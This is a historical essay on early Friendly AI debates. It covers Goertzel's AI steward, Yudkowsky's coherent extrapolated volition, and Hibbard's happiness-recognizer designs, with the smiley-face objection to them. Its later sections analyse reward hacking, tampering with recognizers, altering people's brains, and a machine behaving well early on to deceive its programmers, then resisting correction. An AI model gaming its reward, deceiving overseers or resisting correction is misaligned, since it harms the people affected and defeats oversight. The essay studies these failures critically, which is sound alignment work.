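Goertzel expected technology to become extremely dangerous even if nobody built a superintelligence. Nanotechnology or genetic engineering might eventually let a moderately intelligent person destroy all life on Earth. He didn't believe people would give up these technologies. Having grown up among Marxists, he also had little faith in perfecting human nature through education. He thought altering everyone's brain might work, but many people would refuse. Ordinary safeguards would require a worldwide police state, and rebels might still find ways around it. He thought AI was the best hope, and half-jokingly called the two main options AI Buddha and AI Big Brother.

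Goertzel imagined AI Buddha as a machine with some version of Voluntary Joyous Growth that rewrites itself repeatedly until it is vastly superintelligent. He preferred it to the alternative, AI Big Brother, but considered it riskier. AI Big Brother, which he also called the Singularity Steward, would be only somewhat more intelligent than humans and would try to keep itself and humanity much as they are. It would depend on humans for its survival and would increase its intelligence only in response to something like an alien invasion. He expected the steward to be much easier to build, because its makers would not have to predict the results of endless self-modification.

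The steward's job would be to stop anyone from developing technologies that could destroy humanity. It would search surveillance data for plotters and perhaps scan people's brains for dangerous thoughts. In extreme cases, it might alter the brains of AI researchers who were trying to start a singularity on their own. Goertzel found this unappealing but thought it might be the best option if nobody could soon work out how self-improving machines would behave.

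He also thought people might live very well under a steward. They could form small city-states with others who shared their tastes, free from war and economic need, and growth could continue in safe fields such as mathematics and music. In Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*, robots ruin a similar world because they value human happiness infinitely and human will not at all. Goertzel wanted his steward to override people's choices only to prevent a catastrophe. Hibbard's machine could easily behave like Williamson's robots, because it would have no reason to respect a choice that made someone less happy.

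Goertzel wanted to combine the steward with the global brain, an older idea in which people and machines together form a larger mind. An AI would gather the thoughts of everyone on Earth, combine them into new ideas and send those back for people to develop further. He called such a shared mind a mindplex. The mindplex would promote Voluntary Joyous Growth but prevent a premature transcension. A steward could experiment slowly with selected scientists and would move toward a transcension only if the vast majority of humans agreed.

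This would give ordinary people more say than any plan that left the decision to programmers. But a machine that needs people's agreement should not also supply their ideas, because it could gradually create that agreement itself. Goertzel was more worried about politics. He thought a steward would most likely come from a power bloc that wanted to use it for its own purposes. To prevent this, either the world's political systems would have to become more rational, or a fairly small, well-intentioned group would have to build and deploy the steward. The second route relies on much the same kind of group that he did not want choosing a machine's values.

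Goertzel thought it was too early to choose between Buddha and Big Brother. He recommended rapid and careful research on machines below human intelligence, then a campaign to educate the public. If self-modifying machines then seemed too dangerous, people should build the steward. Otherwise, they should build superintelligent machines as fast as possible and teach those machines the chosen values. His experiments could test whether abstract goals outlast specific ones in weak machines, but they would provide less evidence about strong machines, for the reason Yudkowsky gave in his mannequin example. Goertzel also expected such evidence to have limited value, since a transcension would make all earlier expectations obsolete.

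Goertzel later returned to the idea of a steward. In a paper for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* issue on the Singularity, he asked whether humanity should build a "global AI nanny" to delay the singularity until people understood it better.

### Possibility and actuality

Goertzel had never explained to his own satisfaction why joy, growth and choice in particular should be the basic values. On 19 March 2011 he announced a solution in a blog post, *Joy, Growth and Choice (revisited, hopefully clarified)*. The post describes growth as the change from present possibility to future actuality, as when a seed becomes a plant. Choice is the change from future possibility to present actuality. The seed could become many different plants, but only some of those possibilities become real as it interacts with its environment. Growth without choice might produce everything indiscriminately,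 and choice narrows the results to interesting structures.

Goertzel considered adding reflection, meaning the appearance of the whole within a part, as when people form a mental picture of themselves. He decided this was probably unnecessary, because reflection is so useful for growth that a growing universe would develop it anyway. He offered no comparable definition of joy, writing that "Joy just is."

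The 2011 definitions distinguish growth from choice more clearly, but they weaken the protection that choice gave people in 2004, when it meant that sentient beings should decide their own destiny. Under the new definitions, even the development of a plant involves choice, and human free will is only one example of it. A hailstorm that flattens half the seedlings in a field also counts, because it narrows many possible futures to a few. Whether the machine takes the man's computer and gives it to a superintelligence or leaves him to his game, one possible future becomes actual and the others do not, so choice in this sense no longer counts in his favor.

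## Both sides revise their designs, 2004 to 2008

Goertzel had based his Humane AI on a remark by Yudkowsky about what people wish they were. In May 2004, Yudkowsky turned the same idea into a procedure, which he called collective volition and later coherent extrapolated volition. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he doesn't know that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B.

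The AI would model the minds of all living humans to work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. It would then act on the wishes that these extrapolated people shared. A strong, consistent preference held by 10 percent might cancel a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Where people's wishes conflicted or the AI could not predict them, it would leave the choice open. If the predictions became too chaotic, it would call a programmer or shut down.

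Yudkowsky did not expect the AI to run the world this way forever. Its first task was to find out what people would want in its place, which might be a different AI, a constitution or nothing at all. He was still changing the theory as he wrote, and within two days he doubted that his rules about agreement belonged in the AI's starting design.

### Hibbard's critique

In December 2005, Hibbard called collective volition an improvement on the guidelines he had criticized in 2003, because it did not rely on undefined words such as "valid" and "good." But the programmers would still have to define phrases such as "knew more" precisely enough for a machine, and Yudkowsky admitted that their choices could greatly change the outcome.

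Hibbard thought his earlier complaint about politics still applied, but Yudkowsky still considered accidents by well-meaning researchers the main danger. If terrorists built an AI without knowing how to control its goals, he wrote, it would cover the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an instead of tiny smiley faces, and everyone would die in either case.

Hibbard asked what would happen if collective volition failed. If the institute's AI found people's wishes too chaotic and shut itself down, as Yudkowsky intended it to in that case, Google or the Defense Department could still switch on a machine of another design a month later. Hibbard doubted that the institute could then win a political campaign to stop them, because voters would be getting enormous benefits from increasingly intelligent machines. This is a good objection, because a safe shutdown protects people from Yudkowsky's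 AI but not from anyone else's. Yudkowsky's fallback was to let the programmers try again with a different starting point, such as an idealized generic human.

Hibbard also thought failure was likely. He argued that an AI can predict only a range of possible futures, and that people's wishes may differ from one future to the next, especially since the laws of physics are not settled. He concluded that the theory would have no real impact. He treated collective volition as all or nothing, whereas Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act wherever wishes agree and leave the rest alone. Nearly all humans might want not to be turned into paperclips, to use an example from a later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, and a discovery in physics seems unlikely to change that.

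Hibbard also returned to an old complaint. The machine has to learn what humanity wants before it can act on those wants, and he asked what would motivate it until then. He said the institute thought it could avoid the question by building an "optimization process" with no consciousness instead of a mind. He still held that intelligence depends on reinforcement, and thought that intelligence without it might be too inefficient to be physically possible.

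Yudkowsky does not answer this in his essay, because he deliberately left out how to build the AI. But even if Hibbard was right about reinforcement, the makers could reward the machine at this stage for predicting people accurately instead of for human happiness. Hibbard himself proposed rewarding accurate prediction in the part of a mind that learns how the world works.

Hibbard then claimed that collective volition was similar to his own proposal. He argued that every intelligent machine extrapolates, because intelligence consists of predicting the future and acting on the predictions. Extrapolation therefore belongs in a theory of intelligence rather than a theory of friendliness. Leaving extrapolation aside, he thought Yudkowsky's plan was much like his own, which was to recognize people's happiness, combine it across people by some formula, and give heavy weight to the long term. Yudkowsky's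 AI was also meant to listen more carefully for "no" than for "yes," much as Hibbard's machine counted unhappiness more heavily than happiness.

The two designs give the same answer about Fred, who will be happier with the diamond. They can disagree about the man who wants to know whether his wife is unfaithful, because Hibbard's machine has a reason to hide a painful truth from him. Yudkowsky's machine predicts what he would choose if he fully understood the situation, including how much the truth would hurt, and he might still choose to know. This better-informed man may never exist, so even a machine that is very good at predicting the actual future has no reason to consider his wishes unless its designers decide that they count.

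Yudkowsky gave a related reason for extrapolation in June 2006. People who label examples of happiness for a machine might have labeled them differently if they had known more or thought faster. A machine that reproduces their labels perfectly will also reproduce any mistakes in them.

### Screams, final states and Gödel

Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of a double standard about recognizing emotions. Yudkowsky had ridiculed machines trained on human smiles, but promised that "If we scream, the rules change." Hibbard asked how this AI would reliably recognize a scream if other machines could not recognize a smile. The criticism is only partly fair, because Yudkowsky's AI was to rely on detailed models of people's minds and would change the rules in response to screams it predicted as well as screams it heard. But he did not explain how it would obtain those models or pick out the billions of humans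 it was supposed to model.

Hibbard also objected to computing a "final" human future in advance. History has always been a process without an end, he wrote, and he preferred a machine that kept interacting with people. Yudkowsky had not meant to fix the future. He wanted the AI to give humanity a "breathing space to grow up," after which people would increasingly decide things by direct vote. In June 2004, he had told the SL4 list that collective volition was the function that would determine the AI's code, not an external goal for the AI to satisfy, and that this function might write something else entirely.

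Hibbard still had reason to worry. Yudkowsky expected that the programmers would eventually have to set the AI irrevocably in motion. Before they did, they might appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. Once it was in motion, the AI could overrule living people based on its predictions about them.

Finally, Hibbard addressed the institute's separate plan, described in messages to SL4, for an AI that would come with a mathematical proof that its main goal would never change, however often it rewrote itself. He found the idea interesting but thought it conflicted with the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. The physicist Roger Penrose had argued from this theorem that a machine based on such a system must be less capable than humans, and Hibbard thought the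 institute's AI would probably be such a machine.

This is the weakest part of the critique. Gödel's theorem shows that some true statements have no proof within the system, but not that a statement about this AI's goal would be one of them. Programmers regularly prove properties of particular programs. Most philosophers and logicians also reject Penrose's argument, partly because it assumes that people can tell that their own mathematical reasoning is consistent. Gödel's second theorem, that such a system cannot prove its own consistency, is a bigger problem for the institute's plan because it makes it hard for an AI to prove that it can trust a successor that reasons the same way.

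### A recognizer that keeps learning

By the time he wrote the critique, Hibbard had changed his own design. *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, his paper for a 2004 symposium, describes a mind as a set of learning processes, each with its own inputs, outputs and reward. Some earn reward for accurately predicting what the senses will detect next, and together they build a model of the world. Others learn how to act. Hibbard wanted human happiness to be the only reward for the machine's actions in the world. He thought this reward would be enough to teach the machine language and other social skills, because using them well would please its human teachers.

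In 2001, Hibbard had planned to train the happiness recognizer once and hard-wire the result. In the 2004 design, the recognizer never stops learning, and it is rewarded when the people it currently recognizes as human agree with it. A separate set of processes chooses the machine's actions and is rewarded for human happiness as the recognizer currently defines it.

Hibbard revised his design because he expected people and their world to change, especially once intelligent machines were in use. If a woman replaced her face and voice with artificial ones, a recognizer trained on ordinary faces might mistake her smile for a grimace, or fail to identify her as a person. Under the new design, her friends could tell the machine that she is human and happy, and it would be rewarded for coming to agree with them.

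People can now correct how the machine identifies humans and recognizes happiness, but they still cannot correct the decision to reward happiness. This partly answers Yudkowsky's 2002 question about how the design would recover from its programmers' errors.

The revised reward also gives the machine new ways to cheat. If 90 of the 100 people it recognizes agree with it, it can reach full agreement by no longer recognizing the other 10. It could also persuade people to apply the word "happiness" to something easier to produce. In June 2006, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to judge him on this version instead of the original. Yudkowsky replied that it had the same flaw, because a machine could satisfy it with "tiny molecular speakers" that play sounds of approval.

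### Pleasure and life satisfaction

A recognizer that keeps learning does not by itself prevent the machine from drugging people, a danger Yudkowsky and Schoon had both warned about in 2003. Hibbard had replied to them that drugs bring only short-term happiness. In his 2005 paper on ethics and politics, he changed the reward accordingly, to "expression of long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure."

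Hibbard was drawing on a distinction between two kinds of well-being. Hedonic well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, while eudaimonic well-being consists of living well, for example by developing one's abilities and having close relationships. He cited psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's 2001 review of research on both. He also cited the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's paradox of hedonism, which holds that people who strive for immediate pleasure do not find happiness, while people with a purpose beyond their own pleasure do. Hibbard thought the pleasure seekers overvalued immediate rewards and misunderstood what would make them happy in the long run.

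Hibbard therefore wanted the machine to have an accurate model of what satisfies people and a discount rate that favors the long term. A discount rate sets how much less a reward counts the later it comes. Hibbard gave no figures, but suppose smoking gives a man 5 points of happiness this year and takes away 50 points through illness in thirty years. If rewards lose 10 percent of their value each year, the illness counts for only about 2 points, so the machine gives him cigarettes. If they lose 1 percent a year, it counts for about 37 points, so the machine keeps cigarettes away from him.

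This works against any drug whose pleasure eventually turns to misery, but not against one that never wears off. In June 2006, Robin Lee Powell, an SL4 member, suggested that the machine could find people's pleasure centers and leave them switched on. Hibbard pointed to the distinction in his 2005 paper. Powell replied that permanent pleasure would be long-term satisfaction, and that the machine could switch on "satisfaction centers" instead. Hibbard answered that most people would not recognize such a life as satisfying, because they associate satisfaction with being active, loving someone and doing meaningful work. He said the machine would learn to share their view.

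Hibbard's answer depends on his 2004 change, because human observers have to show the machine what a satisfied life looks like. Together, the two changes make the machine less likely to fill the world with blissful addicts. But a machine that can rewire brains could also produce people who hold jobs, love their families and sincerely report that they are satisfied, because it has removed their ability to want anything else.

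Choosing life satisfaction as the measure also weakens Hibbard's appeal to eudaimonic well-being. Researchers in the hedonic tradition routinely measure happiness partly by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives. On many eudaimonic views, someone can be satisfied with a life that is not going well.

### A new social contract

*The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (Hibbard, 2008) extended the requirement to every very powerful mind. Hibbard argued that existing laws and customs assume that people have roughly equal intelligence and similar motives and life spans. An inheritance tax, for example, limits a family's fortune only if its members die. Some people were already nearly a million times richer than average. Hibbard expected that if they could buy intelligence in proportion to their wealth and live indefinitely, they would eventually own and rule the world.

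He did not think the law would protect everyone else, because it already gives different rights to minds of different ability. Children have a separate legal system, and in the early twentieth century the United States and other countries forcibly sterilized people with mental disabilities. Such distinctions might one day put ordinary humans at a disadvantage.

Hibbard therefore proposed a bargain in which a mind could become significantly more intelligent than ordinary humans only if it valued the lasting life satisfaction of every other intelligent mind. The rule covered machines, people with enhanced brains and people who had moved into machines. He had earlier conceded that human minds would not be themselves without their selfish emotions. In 2005, he suggested that people who adopted the new values would at first be the same people, because the values would change their behavior only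 gradually, though they might eventually become someone else.

The 2008 rule also meets critics' 2003 objection that human happiness was too narrow a goal, because it covers other intelligent minds too. But Hibbard left it to general human consensus to determine which things have minds and what they feel, and that consensus can be badly wrong. In a slave society, the machine might have learned that enslaved people felt little pain, and it would have corrected the mistake only once most people had. Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate people's wishes partly to discover such errors sooner.

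Hibbard had also changed his mind about how to combine different people's happiness. In 2004, he suggested giving unhappiness extra weight and counting the dead at the lowest possible score. In 2005, he turned to Rawls's principle of helping the least happy, and in 2008 he went back to giving unhappiness extra weight.

In the earlier example, nine people score 8 and one scores 1, with 5 as the neutral point. If points below neutral count double, the nine contribute 27 points and the tenth subtracts 8, for a total of 19. If the tenth person dies and counts as a 0, the total falls to 17, so the machine has no reason to favor the death. Unlike the rule from Rawls, this rule still works after people have died.

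Hibbard also claimed that the extra weight would prevent a majority from oppressing a minority. But if nine of ten people could each gain a point by pushing the tenth from 1 to 0, the weighted total would rise from 19 to 26, and the machine would approve. A heavier weight would protect this one person, but a large enough majority could overcome any fixed weight.

Yudkowsky had no solution to this problem either. He acknowledged that if 80 percent of humanity turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20 percent. He refused to write a bill of rights into the AI to prevent this, because he thought programmers who did so would be taking over the world. He would allow at most a Last Judge with an off switch.

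Hibbard took the idea of a social contract from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who held that people accept limits on themselves partly because even the weakest can threaten the strongest. A superintelligence would have nothing to fear from humans. The contract can therefore protect them only if the superintelligence's makers build in the right values beforehand, so regulators have to reach every maker in time. In his abstract for *The Ethics of Artificial and Augmented Intelligence*, Hibbard conceded that this would be difficult in a world of many sovereign nations. He also thought increasing people's intelligence would probably be much easier than changing their values.

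## The smiley-face objection, 2006 to 2008

While Hibbard was revising his design, Yudkowsky used the 2001 version as an example of how a well-meant plan could destroy the world. The example appeared in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk," a chapter he wrote for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Cirkovic. By June 2006, Yudkowsky had sent a draft to SL4 and other mailing lists. He called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to replace their links to *Creating Friendly AI* with links to the chapter.

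### Clouds and tanks

Yudkowsky described two ways to fail at building a Friendly AI. In a philosophical failure, the builders choose the wrong goal, so the AI does no good even if it works as planned. For example, a programmer might build an AI to impose communism because he believes it will make people happy. If he is wrong, the AI cannot abandon communism even after learning this, because he made communism its goal instead of happiness. In a technical failure, the code does not do what the builders think it does.

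Hibbard's plan does state its goal, which is human happiness. Yudkowsky used the plan as his example of technical failure. He quoted the paragraph of the 2001 column in which Hibbard proposed to train simple machines to recognize happiness and then hard-wire the result into more intelligent ones, and he followed the quotation with a story.

The US Army wants to use a neural network, a program made of simple connected units that adjust during training, to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train the network on half of each set, then test it on the rest, and it gets every picture right. But the Pentagon finds in its own tests that the network does no better than chance. The researchers photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network learned to recognize the weather.

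Yudkowsky admitted in a footnote that the story "may be apocryphal," because he could not find a first-hand report. He added that such failures are a serious concern for people who build real neural networks. The researchers' test was a sensible check for a network that had merely memorized its training pictures, but it could not detect a coincidence that ran through all 200 pictures.

Yudkowsky then asked whether a network trained to tell smiling people from frowning ones would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If it did, a superintelligence that got its reward from the network might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, much like the mannequins he had described to Hibbard in 2003.

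The tank network failed when the weather changed, but Hibbard's machine would change its own circumstances by becoming more powerful. At first, the programmers would be smarter than the machine and could rewrite it without its consent. It could get smiles only by doing the tasks they set, so they would see nothing wrong. Later, it could manufacture whatever the recognizer accepts and resist anyone who tried to correct it.

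Yudkowsky expected readers to reply that a superintelligence would surely know that its makers had not meant this. He answered, "The code is the AI," meaning that no separate machine looks over the code and returns it if it contains a mistake. He thought that with enough effort somebody might write a real version of Do-What-I-Mean, an instruction programmers joke about, but Hibbard's proposal did not include one.

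### Hibbard's objections

Hibbard replied on 5 June with three objections. One was that he had never proposed using a neural network like the Army's, so Yudkowsky was blaming him for the failure of someone else's idea. This is true, because the 2001 column does not specify a method. But the comparison was not far-fetched, because Hibbard had mentioned neural networks in the paragraph before the one Yudkowsky quoted, as one of the learning machines researchers were turning to.

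In *Reply to AIRisk*, a web page answering Yudkowsky's chapter, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by describing a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face. Hibbard thought this showed a "preference for drama over reason." He also argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence would be able to build a recognizer more accurate than any human, which would not mistake a molecular smiley face for a person.

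Finally, he asked Yudkowsky to criticize his 2004 design, in which the recognizer keeps learning, instead of one he had replaced.

Yudkowsky answered Hibbard the next day. He said that for some years he had made the same kind of mistake himself, judging a machine stupid when it did not aim at what he wanted. He insisted that the tank story illustrated a general problem with supervised learning, or learning from examples labeled by people, and that Hibbard had neither described an algorithm that avoided the problem nor warned his readers about it. If Hibbard could dismiss any objection as a matter of poor implementation, Yudkowsky wrote, then he himself could claim that Friendly AI needs only a computer program and treat the choice of program as a detail. He would have preferred to criticize AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner, because it was precise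 enough that Hutter could not dismiss objections as poor implementation, but explaining it would have taken too much space.

On 7 June, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to say whether reinforcement learning must fail to produce intelligence or must fail to produce friendliness. He argued that the tank network failed at intelligence, as did the part of Yudkowsky's imaginary machine that recognized people. Hibbard said that Yudkowsky should use a strong design if he wanted to show a failure of friendliness, and listed six conditions for one. Several restated features of Hibbard's revised design, such as a recognizer that keeps learning, the lowest score for the dead and extra weight for unhappiness. He also wanted the recognizer to be as accurate as any human, and the machine to combine people's happiness in a way, such as averaging, that gives it no reason to change the number of people.

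Yudkowsky compared these conditions to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. He said he was discussing friendliness, although he also doubted that reinforcement learning was enough for intelligence. Hibbard later used this doubt to argue that a machine without intelligence would be no threat. But an intelligent machine built by another method could still use a happiness recognizer to choose its goals, and the recognizer could make the same mistakes.

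### Telling things apart and classifying them

On 12 June, Yudkowsky answered Hibbard's charge of contradiction. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a molecular smiley face from a human smile. Any computer can tell two photographs apart by comparing their pixels. But deciding whether both count as smiles requires a rule that the photographs do not contain.

He reversed the tank story. Suppose the researchers had wanted a network to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones, and had trained it on the same photographs with the same labels. If it had learned to detect tanks instead, the mistake would have looked just as stupid. Even a vastly larger network could make either mistake.

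Yudkowsky then imagined training an AI on three human smiles labeled "plus" and on dogs, cats, boats and cars labeled "minus." Once superintelligent, the AI encounters two more human smiles and three molecular smiley faces. One rule accepts only the human smiles, and another accepts all five. Both rules fit the training examples, which included no molecular faces. Which rule the AI follows depends on how it generalizes.

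Yudkowsky repeated the argument two years later in a blog post, *Magical Categories*, and added a calculation to show how little the examples narrow down the possible rules. A 256-by-256 image has 65,536 pixels, each black or white, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A rule for smiles classifies each image as a smile or not, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. A machine that learns from examples must therefore already favor some rules over others.

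The same is true of people, who nevertheless agree about most smiles. Hibbard relied on this agreement in his last reply, on 15 June. He wrote that there is a broad consensus about what counts as human, and that an intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn it. He accepted Yudkowsky's suggestion that the machine should "classify in the same way humans do," which was clearer than saying it should recognize things accurately. He also stressed that reinforcement learning is a framework that covers many algorithms, and counted evolution and the scientific method as examples of it.

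The appeal to consensus is a good answer to the argument about the number of rules, which shows that a machine could learn the wrong rule but gives no reason to think it will. Hibbard's appeal to the breadth of his framework is weaker. It lets him distance his proposal from the tank network, but a framework that includes both evolution and science is too broad to be used to predict whether a particular recognizer will classify smiles correctly.

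In the 2008 post, Yudkowsky argued that consensus might not be enough, because people draw the boundaries of many categories according to what they value, and new technology creates cases that require new moral judgments. He cited Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine what to do about her, because nobody there was on life support and the people labeling the pictures would never have had to consider the questions her case raised.

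Whether something counts as a smile also depends on why the question is being asked. Someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though she is only paint, but would not want a superintelligence to fill the galaxy with Mona Lisas. Yudkowsky thought Hibbard found the molecular faces obviously wrong because Hibbard was judging them by what he wanted the machine to do. Yudkowsky used the term "the fallacy of magical categories" for the mistake of expecting a simple word such as "happiness" to supply everything the AI needs.

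These examples show that no training set can settle every future case. They are weaker evidence that a machine would misclassify molecular smiley faces, because almost everyone already agrees on how to classify those.

### Was the column peer-reviewed?

Yudkowsky began the post by saying that Hibbard's proposal had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, so he was not attacking a straw man. In June 2006 he had said he chose the passage because it came from a "peer-reviewed AI journal". The book's editors wanted contributors to name the people they disagreed with, but most of the arguments Yudkowsky wanted to answer came from conversations or e-mails, and he thought it unfair to hold e-mails to the standards of a journal paper.

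He was almost certainly wrong about the peer review. Hibbard opened the text with the words "This column," described it as a summary of a book draft and invited comments. It appeared in VisFiles, a regular column in *Computer Graphics* that he wrote himself or gave to invited guests. In *Goodbye*, his last column, Hibbard (2003) thanked three people for editorial support and did not mention referees. Hibbard seems never to have pointed out the error in the 2006 exchange, where he called the column a paper himself.

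The mistake does not affect the technical argument. Hibbard had also published the plan in a book, so Yudkowsky was right that it was not a straw man. But the mistake weakens his reason for singling out this passage, which was probably reviewed no more than other magazine columns.

Hibbard also complained that the quotation was out of date. Yudkowsky refused to replace it with a passage from the 2004 paper, because he thought no passage there would make as much sense to outsiders and that both designs had the same flaw. He said critics could quote *Creating Friendly AI* in the same way, provided they made clear that he had since changed his views. By then he could hardly think of a positive proposal in it that he still considered correct. The published chapter kept the 2001 quotation but added a footnote that described the newer design and directed readers to Hibbard's reply.

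Hibbard now rejected hard-wired recognition and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 column, but he was not sure that such a machine would fail. He did not add his note about the column's error until 2012. In 2006 he still thought the machine might realize that people would be happier if they could take on new physical forms and still be recognized as human, and might update its recognizer to allow this. Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard was imagining himself in the machine's place. The criticism is fair, because the machine would evaluate the update with its existing recognizer, which does not count the happiness of anyone it does not recognize as human.

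### Three kinds of failure

The dispute over smiley faces involves three different problems, which need different solutions:

- **Misjudgment:** the recognizer gives a good score to something that is not a happy person, such as a molecular smiley face.
- **Tampering:** the machine interferes with the recognizer or its inputs, for example by playing it a recording of a cheerful crowd. Researchers call this wireheading.
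- **Alteration:** the machine changes people so that they are easily made happy.

The tank story is only about misjudgment. Yudkowsky mentioned tampering elsewhere in the chapter, where he warned programmers not to rely on a "reward button" that a smarter AI could take from them. That June, Robin Lee Powell suggested that the machine could alter people by leaving their pleasure centers switched on.

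In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky also imagined a recognizer that classifies every human expression exactly as Hibbard would. Even then, he wrote, a superintelligence would tear off people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and copy them. If the aim is happiness, the recognizer still misjudges these faces, because it correctly identifies smiles but not happiness. If the machine instead rewired people's brains so that they smiled sincerely, the recognizer would make no mistake. By the chapter's definitions, this would be a philosophical failure, because the machine would be doing what its makers had asked.

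An example with invented numbers shows why a powerful machine would favor these options. Suppose it has 1,000,000 units of resources and its reward is the sum of its recognizer's scores.

| What the machine does | Cost of each | Score for each | Total score for 1,000,000 units |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Improves a person's life | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Builds a lifelike mannequin (misjudgment) | 50 | 2 | 40,000 |
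| Makes a molecular smiley face (misjudgment) | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Plays the recognizer a recording of a million happy people (tampering) | 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Alters a person's brain (alteration) | 20 | 10 | 500,000 |

Here the recognizer distinguishes molecular faces from happy people well, giving each face only one ten-thousandth of a happy person's score. But a face takes so few resources that the machine can make a trillion of them, which together score 100,000 times as much as helping people. For helping people to score higher, the engineers would have to reduce the score for each face to less than a hundred-millionth of a point.

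A weak machine can only do what the first row describes, so it helps people and pleases its makers. One reader of *Magical Categories* pointed out that a machine that could foresee its later power would hardly care about these early smiles, since 10,000 points are trivial compared with a billion. It would behave well mainly to deceive its programmers.

The engineers could also make the recognizer ignore anything that scores below 5, which would eliminate both the mannequins and the molecular faces in the table. The machine would then look for the cheapest object that scores 5 or more. If a better mannequin scores 6 and costs 100, the machine can earn 60,000 points from mannequins, still six times what it earns by helping people.

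Hibbard's condition about averaging makes more difference than Yudkowsky allowed, but it rules out only the less convincing fakes. If the machine maximizes the average score of everything it recognizes as a person, making a molecular face with a score of 0.001 would lower that average. But any fake convincing enough to score above the average would still raise it. If 100 people have an average score of 6 and the machine adds 9,900 fakes that each score 10, the average rises to 9.96.

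### If the recognizer is fixed

Hibbard's promise of better-than-human accuracy addresses misjudgment, but a fixed recognizer would also need to be accurate about things nobody had yet made. Suppose it wrongly accepts one in a billion of the objects a machine could build. Engineers who test it on a million of these objects, chosen at random, will probably find no errors. A superintelligence that considers a trillion designs will find about a thousand that the recognizer wrongly accepts, and it can mass-produce whichever is easiest to make. Hibbard noted that face-recognition systems were already good at identifying people in surveillance video, but most of those people are not trying to fool the system, and his machine would have a strong reason to fool its recognizer.

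A fixed recognizer also removes the contradiction Hibbard saw in Yudkowsky's scenario. The engineers train the recognizer first and then build a much more intelligent machine around it. The rest of the machine can learn exactly how a smiley face differs from a person while the recognizer keeps rewarding it for both. A later argument was about whether a machine that understood happiness so well would still pursue the recognizer's version of it.

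Accuracy does not prevent tampering. A recognizer that correctly identifies every person in a recording will give the recording a high score, because it cannot detect that the people are not there. None of Hibbard's three objections addresses this problem.

An accurate recognizer also does not prevent the machine from altering people. In the table, the machine earns fifty times as much by changing people's brains as by improving their lives, and the recognizer correctly classifies the altered people as happy. Defining happiness as lasting life satisfaction does not prevent this either, since the machine could make people sincerely satisfied with whatever they have.

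Hibbard asked Powell why a machine that understood people as well as Powell would do something to them that they clearly would not want. Powell answered that he cared about what people say they want, whereas Hibbard's machine cared only about what makes them happy. Hibbard replied that what people say is a very important part of how they express their emotions, so the machine would take it into account.

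That is true while they are protesting. Suppose a woman scores −10 for the day of terror before her brain is altered, and 10 for every day afterwards because she is delighted with the result. After a thousand happy days, her total is 9,990. Hibbard had given extra weight to the long term to stop the machine from handing out cigarettes, but here that weighting makes her day of protest count for almost nothing.

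### If the recognizer keeps learning

The 2004 design handles misjudgment better. When the machine builds its first mannequin, people can object, and the recognizer can learn to give mannequins a lower score. This would work well for a machine that tries new things slowly and in public. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody could correct the recognizer about things the machine was still too weak to make, and that once it was superintelligent, people's "frantic frowns" would be far outweighed by the smiley faces. In the table, a thousand people scoring −10 each would subtract only 10,000 from the billion points.

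That reply works against the fixed design but does not quite fit the newer one, in which people's objections also change what the recognizer accepts. Yudkowsky's other example, the molecular speakers that play sounds of approval, fits the newer design better. The recognizer learns from whatever it currently recognizes as human, so if it mistakes the speakers for people, they can outvote everyone else. It must therefore already be roughly right about who is human before people can correct its mistakes about happiness. In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined the machine mass-producing things that it put in the same category as approving programmers. These would all say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

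The two parts of the 2004 design also have conflicting incentives. Only the recognizer is rewarded for agreeing with people. If the part that chooses the machine's actions is earning 40,000 points from mannequins, it will lose those points as soon as people correct the recognizer, so it has an incentive to hide the mannequins or keep people from complaining.

Tampering becomes easier because the machine can now fake people's agreement as well as their happiness. A recording of a million people saying that mannequins are happy would corrupt the recognizer's definition of happiness, on which every later score would depend.

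A recognizer that keeps learning discourages the machine from altering people only while most people's judgment remains unaltered. At first, unaltered people can teach the recognizer that their altered neighbors are not really satisfied, so the machine gains nothing by altering more people. This is the best part of Hibbard's answer to Powell, and a fixed recognizer lacks this protection. But if the machine can alter enough people before the others have taught the recognizer to reject the change, the altered majority will sincerely report that they are satisfied, and the recognizer will be rewarded for agreeing with them.

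## Goertzel against the demand for proven safety, 2010 to 2012

While Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued over what a superintelligent machine should value, Goertzel kept trying to build one. In 2008 the institute and his company, Novamente LLC, provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source AI project that began with code from Novamente. He also became the institute's director of research, but gave up the title after the institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, and stayed on as an adviser.

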